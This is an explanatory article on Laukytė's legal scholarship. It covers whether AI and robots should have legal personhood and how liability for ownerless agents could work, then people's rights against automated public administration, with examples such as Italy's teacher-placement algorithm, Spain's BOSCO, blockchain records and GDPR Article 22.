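In both 2017 and 2021 Laukytė wanted the law to treat robots and companies alike, but she drew opposite conclusions from the comparison. In 2017 she used companies as evidence that a right-holder need not be human, and argued that a robot that met her four conditions could be a person in the same sense as a company. By 2021 she thought companies had gained too much from being persons. She no longer sought personhood for robots and wanted to drop the metaphor of personhood for companies as well. The change was not entirely abrupt, since she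 had already warned in 2017 against using the growth of corporate rights to justify further rights for anyone.

She kept the idea that rights should fit their holder. In a note to *The intelligent machine*, she distinguishes two ways of doing this. The law can fit rights to the holder's abilities, so that the holder can reach its full potential, which was the idea behind her enabling rights. It can also fit them to the purposes the holder is meant to serve. For example, if a parcel-sorting robot could also learn to play chess, a right fitted to its abilities might give it the chance to learn, while a right fitted to its purpose would cover only what it needs for sorting parcels.

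The right approach depends on what robots are, and Laukytė now takes them to be "more means than ends in themselves", which favours the approach based on purposes. She calls her argument a work in progress and says that the future evolution of robots may lead her to revise this view, but she gives no test for deciding when a robot has become an end in itself. Her 2017 conditions might have served as one, but they concern whether an agent can take part in a system of obligations, which a very capable tool could conceivably do.

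An intelligent machine can therefore have rights. Personless, Inc. owns a factory and sues its debtors, so it is a legal person in the technical sense. Her proposal removes the word "person" more completely than it removes the legal status. In practice, it would shift the burden of argument. Denying a right to a "person" seems to require an explanation, but with a machine, whoever wants to grant the right has to explain why.

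### Does a new label help?

Mocanu finds the metaphor "somewhat unhelpful" because there is no agreed definition of intelligence or consciousness, and people have only limited means of detecting either in others. Laukytė could reply that "machine" is the important half of the phrase, since it leads judges to ask what the thing is for. That question helps decide which rights a machine should have once it has some, but not which machines should have any. A thermostat also has a purpose, and if intelligence is what sets Personless, Inc. apart from it, the law needs a definition of intelligence.

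The metaphor also leaves open who pays for harm. In a note, Laukytė quotes a reviewer of the article who remarked that nobody can hold a watermill liable for killing a fish. The owner of a mill that kills a neighbour's fish may well have to pay for them. But Personless, Inc. has no owner, so its victims can recover only what the company itself has. They need a rule that makes the company liable, even if such a rule sounds stranger when the company is called a machine.

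Liability law can determine who is responsible for harm whatever legal status the machine has. Laukytė's earlier work on air traffic divided liability among people and organisations without deciding what an automated system was, and *Beyond Personhood* likewise treats liability and personhood as separate issues. But the paper adds that strict liability and similar rules often depend on an identifiable defendant and a clear chain of causation, which complex AI systems may not offer. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025 after member states failed to agree and companies resisted. Mocanu cites the opposing argument that legal personality would strengthen liability, because a victim could pursue the AI system directly instead of developers and suppliers around the world. This would help the victim only if the system had money or insurance.

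The Finnish legal philosopher Visa Kurki offers a way to limit the rights of corporations and AI without changing the vocabulary. Wojtczak summarises his Bundle Theory as the view that legal personhood is a cluster of separate but interconnected elements, which is why a child or a company can have some and lack others. Kurki's *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) applies the theory to AI and treats whether an AI could hold claims against others, bear duties and act in commerce as separate questions, so a yes to one does not settle the rest.

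If Kurki is right, the step from "the corporation is a person" to "the corporation has religious freedom" is a bad inference, and lawyers can reject it while still calling corporations persons. Laukytė's best reply is that courts make the inference anyway. The disagreement is then about how much the word influences judges. *Hobby Lobby* is some evidence that it does influence them, but the Court had to interpret a statute that contained the word "person", so the case is weaker evidence of what judges do when they are free to choose their terms.

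### AI personhood in 2025 and 2026

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), a recent case for AI personhood, takes a view much like Kurki's. It treats personhood as a bundle of obligations, some owed by the entity to society and others owed by society to the entity, which society can put together differently for different entities. The paper compares an ownerless AI agent that causes harm to a ship, which maritime law can treat as answerable for a debt. If the agent had obligations of its own, there would be someone to hold accountable. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay the creditors. An AI agent with a funded account would offer them something similar, but if the agent had no assets, they could not enforce a judgment against it.

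Joanna Bryson, a scholar of AI ethics, argues against any such status in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026). She holds that nobody can build an artefact that is a peer to a human, and that anything easy to manufacture and copy would become "a vector of power for capital" if given responsibility. A firm might, for instance, divide a dangerous business among a thousand copies of an agent, each with very little money, and leave the victims to sue the copies. This argument about copying is stronger than the one about peers, because the law already makes companies persons even though they are not peers of human beings.

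Bryson also says that corporations are not people, which brings her close to Laukytė. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) similarly opposes personhood for both corporations and chatbots. But Bryson rules out legal personhood for artefacts permanently, while Laukytė might reconsider if robots changed enough. Chesterman (2026) thinks existing law can handle near-term accountability gaps, but he too accepts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might force lawyers to rethink legal personality.

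In 2022 Idaho passed a law denying personhood to AI, and Utah did the same in 2024, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, took the opposite position in June 2026, when he outlined "non-human corporations" in a *Financial Times* article, according to Brakel's *Should AIs be people too?* (2026). The name suggests something like Bayern's company, but with government approval.

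*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes restricting what ownerless agents can do. Every obligation would attach to a legal person, and an agent set up to act on its own behalf could not register, because registration would require clear ownership. An agent that lost its owner would lose its authority once its credential expired or it went too long without checking in, and systems in the scheme would then refuse to deal with it. The paper leaves open whether the law should recognise such an agent as a person. The agent could still operate outside the scheme, and anyone it harmed there would face the problem of finding someone who had to pay, which troubled the European Parliament in 2017.

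## People's rights against automated systems, and advice to the European Commission

Much of Laukyte's work since 2022 concerns people affected by automated systems rather than the legal status of the systems. Her article *Averting enfeeblement and fostering empowerment* (2022) connected algorithmic rights (rights for people affected by algorithms) with the right to good administration. She then examined how blockchain would affect that right in "Blockchain and the Right to Good Administration", her contribution to the Indiana Journal of Global Legal Studies' *Digital Transformations of Government* (2023).

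### The right to good administration

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles everyone to have EU institutions handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. Under the same article, an institution must hear a person before taking a measure that would harm them, and it must give reasons for its decisions. People may see their own files, within the limits of confidentiality and business secrecy. The EU must make good any damage its staff cause in the course of their duties. Anyone may write to the institutions in one of the treaty languages and must get an answer in that language.

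If an EU agency plans to withdraw a researcher's grant because it thinks she missed a deadline, it has to let her see the file and listen to her before it decides. If she can show that she met the deadline, the agency avoids a mistake that a court might otherwise have to correct years later.

Article 41 mentions only EU bodies, but Laukyte finds the same foundations in the Spanish, Italian and Lithuanian constitutions. The EU's Court of Justice also treats good administration as a general principle of law, which binds national authorities whenever they apply EU law.

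Laukyte would like the right to become global. She accepts that the United States does not recognise it, since due process there protects people only if the law already gives them an entitlement, such as food stamps. She still finds the idea of good administration in American cases, including the 1952 Supreme Court decision *United States v. L.A. Tucker Truck Lines*. But that decision does little to support her argument, because it requires people to raise objections while an agency can still correct its mistake, which puts the duty on the person objecting rather than on the agency.

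Her other argument is based on democracy instead of precedent. She doubts that a state without a duty to administer well could count as democratic, and she derives the citizen's right from that duty. This may be a good reason for a legislature to adopt the right, but it does not give anyone outside the EU a claim they could take to court.

### When nobody can explain the decision

Software can deprive people of these guarantees even if officials mean well. In the same issue of the Indiana Journal of Global Legal Studies, María Estrella Gutiérrez David describes an algorithm that Italy's education ministry used to assign teachers to schools. It sent thousands of them hundreds of kilometres from home, while some colleagues with lower scores got posts in their own province.

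A teachers' union won access to the source code, but that was not enough to establish how the program worked. The ministry had not supplied documentation for the underlying database, and some files were locked, so the experts had to copy the code by hand. One phase alone ran to 29,600 lines. In 2019 Italy's Council of State held that being unable to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts was enough to invalidate the whole procedure.

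Spain has had a similar dispute over BOSCO, a program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The civic group Civio said the program was wrongly rejecting eligible applicants and asked for its source code. A court refused the request in December 2021, citing intellectual property and public security, but the Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025. Laukyte uses the electricity discount as her main example when she discusses blockchain.

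### Blockchain and the electricity discount

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. The computers check each new entry by an agreed procedure and add it to a block. A hash, a code calculated from the block's contents, makes later changes easy to detect. Cryptocurrencies are the best-known use, but governments have also tried blockchains for land registries and voting.

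Laukytė thinks blockchain could strengthen each part of the right to good administration. A person who applied for the discount could follow the application through the system and see when and how to ask for a hearing. If officials refused the application without a hearing, the applicant could see the omission, and so could the Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about public bodies. People could look up their own files at any time. If the tax and welfare authorities linked their blockchains, someone who moved house might need to report the new address only once. A blockchain can also record whether and when officials gave reasons for a decision, though it cannot give the reasons itself.

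An ordinary database with a public login could do much of this. A blockchain adds protection against officials altering the record afterwards, but that protection depends on who runs the computers. If one ministry controlled all of them, it could change the record on its own. Laukytė expects several public bodies to verify the data, which would be safer, and the Ombudsman could also hold a copy.

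She also sees that officials could fail to update the record. An applicant who relied on it might then miss a deadline. The technology protects only the information someone has entered, so it cannot fill in a missing update.

In 2018, West Virginia became the first American state to offer a blockchain-based voting app, Voatz, but it decided against using it in its 2020 primaries after researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found security problems. Laukytė cites the case and considers caution about elections justified, although she thinks voting could benefit greatly from blockchain.

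Her most serious worry is about smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that act automatically once certain conditions hold. She imagines a large family that receives the electricity discount until one of the children comes of age. A smart contract could end the discount that same day, even if the family still qualified because of its low income. The family would have no chance to object first, and would pay the full price while its new application was processed. Laukytė calls this speculation, since welfare systems were not yet using smart contracts.

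The danger is real but not unique to blockchain, since any program can be written to stop a payment on a child's birthday. A smart contract could also be written to notify the family, wait thirty days and pass any reply to an official before ending the discount. Laukytė says that nobody can stop such a contract from executing, which is a reason to write this hearing into it from the start.

### Mistakes that affect thousands of people

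If the program did contain this mistake, it would affect every family in the same position. Sanchez-Graells, a professor of law at Bristol, argues in *Resh(AI)ping good administration* that Article 41 deals badly with such cases because it protects people one at a time. He cites Laukyte's 2022 article when discussing whether courts could solve the problem by interpreting Article 41 broadly or whether legislators must act. He doubts that interpretation would be enough.

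He identifies two gaps. The first is that Article 41 mostly protects people only once an authority is about to decide their individual cases, but with AI the important choices come earlier, when the authority selects and configures the system, and nobody can challenge those choices in advance. The second gap is that the law treats a mistake the same way whether it affects one person or a hundred thousand, since each person has to bring a separate claim. The courts could not cope with so many claims, and people with little at stake would probably not sue at all.

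Sanchez-Graells therefore wants an independent authority to license AI systems before public bodies use them. People would have a right not to be affected by decisions from an unlicensed system. A public body that learned of possible harm would have to suspend the system, put things right for everyone affected without waiting for claims, and report the problem to the licensing authority.

The grading of English school-leavers in 2020 supports the second half of his proposal. The pandemic had stopped their exams, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set their grades. According to Gutiérrez David, the algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of the about 700,000 grades that schools had proposed. After several days of protest, Ofqual went back to the schools' grades. Students did not have to prove one by one that the algorithm had treated them unfairly, but this was because of public pressure,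 not a legal duty.

Laukyte's blockchain article allows a partial reply, since the Ombudsman could review the whole record and notice that thousands of discounts had ended without a hearing. Laukyte concedes that the office might need more money, staff and technical knowledge to do this. It would also need more power, because the European Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy.

Even with licensing, people would still need individual hearings. An inspector can find out in advance that a program ends discounts too early, but cannot know that a particular family has lost half its income, so the family has to be able to tell someone. Sanchez-Graells's proposal works best as an addition to the rights Laukyte defends, and he presents it as an extension of Article 41.

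### Freedom from digital technologies

Better digital administration is of limited use to people who would rather not deal with the state online. In *Understanding Freedom in the Age of Machines*, a paper for a computer ethics conference in Chicago, Laukyte (2023) asks whether people are still free to live without digital technologies, though she does not oppose the technologies themselves.

She starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between two kinds of freedom. Negative freedom is the area in which a person can act without interference from others. Positive freedom concerns who or what controls a person's actions. A gambler whom nobody forces into the casino has negative freedom, but he may lack positive freedom if he cannot stop himself from going in. Laukyte treats positive freedom more simply, as what people exercise when they decide to do something within the space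 negative freedom leaves them.

Freedom from digital technologies is negative in this sense, because it is the space in which someone can live without digital interference from the state, companies or other people. Laukytė thinks this space is very small, and she finds evidence of it in data protection, labour and administrative law.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For example, a program might refuse a loan without anyone looking at the application. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, put their side of the case and contest the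 decision.

Laukytė values this right because it lets people take an active part in decisions about them instead of being "boxes of data". But it covers only decisions made without human involvement. If a bank employee approves whatever the program recommends, the bank can say that a human decided. She calls this procedural "makeup" and rejects the assumption that human involvement always improves a decision.

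The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, after her paper. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Having a bank employee merely approve the result may therefore no longer be enough to avoid Article 22. The court did not specify how much independent thought the employee must give the decision, so Laukytė's criticism still applies to less obvious cases.

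The right to disconnect lets employees ignore work emails, messages and calls in their free time. No EU law established it when Laukytė wrote, but France had introduced it and other countries, including Spain, had followed. In Spain it covers everyone in an organisation, including senior executives, and employers must take measures to make it effective. Some ask staff to send emails only during working hours.

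Laukytė considers the right to disconnect the closest match to freedom from digital technologies, because it exists to keep them out of people's private lives. Its main weakness is that it excludes freelancers, who make up a growing share of workers. It is also hard to use for employees whose pay depends on results or customer satisfaction. A salesperson who ignores a client on Saturday may lose the commission, even if the employer never complains. The right also doesn't address how employers assign working hours.

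Article 14 of Spain's Law 39/2015 lets individuals choose whether to communicate with public bodies electronically, unless they are required to do so. Its purpose is to include people who lack the skills or equipment to use online services. Laukytė points out that, oddly, this right sounds negative, as a right *not* to use digital means, but serves a positive freedom, access to the state. She explains that digital communication has become the norm, so the law now has to make an exception for paper and personal visits.

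She concedes that the exception is weak, because it does not apply to private organisations such as banks and the state can require electronic communication. In her translation of Article 14, a public body may also change the means of communication that a person has chosen, which makes the right look more like a privilege. This translation seems mistaken, because the pronoun in the Spanish text is singular and refers to the person, so the citizen may switch at any time. The right is still conditional, but it is stronger than she suggests, since the law also requires authorities to establish that a group of individuals has access to the necessary means before imposing electronic communication on it.

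Laukyte connects it with what the researcher Chisnall calls digital slavery, the condition of people who must follow an online system's reasoning without being able to see or question it. The word "slavery" is hard to justify for someone filling in a tax form, and a visit to an office might not help. The official behind the counter may type the answers into the same system. Article 14 protects the choice of how to communicate, while the protection against a purely automated decision has to come from Article 22. (Laukyte has also written about slavery and AI with Lorena María Arismendy Mengual, in "AI in supply chains: freedom from slavery revisited" for the Deusto Journal of Human Rights.)

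Laukytė admits that the rights do not fit together neatly. Employees have to be online during working hours, citizens can often deal with the state offline, and Article 22 does not stop computers from processing people's data. It is therefore doubtful that the law already contains a single freedom from digital technologies. A general freedom would be most useful where the existing rights do not apply, for example when a bank closes its last branch and tells customers to use an app. Laukytė does not discuss whether the bank, its other customers or the state should pay to keep a branch open.

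### The European Group on Ethics

Laukytė also advises on such questions through the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. The University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack, Chair of the European Group on Ethics in Science* (2025) describes it as an independent body, established in 1991, that advises the European Commission and its president. It deals with laws and policies where new technologies raise ethical, social or fundamental rights questions. Its subjects have included democracy, crisis management, genome editing, AI and the future of work.

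According to EU Reporter's *New members of the European Group on Ethics in Science* (2022), the Commission appointed 15 members to the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies in January 2022 for three years. They came from law, the natural and social sciences, philosophy and ethics. The group's *Interfacing between ethics and policy* lists Laukyte among them, with Prainsack as chair. In February 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reappointed Prainsack for another three years.

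The group's opinion *Democracy in the Digital Age* dates from 2023, during the term that began with Laukyte's appointment. Such opinions are collective, so they are poor evidence of any one member's views. Laukyte's own position is clearer in her blockchain article, where she treats fundamental rights as "nonnegotiable" and holds that the EU's public sector cannot use a technology that does not comply with them, whatever its other promised benefits.
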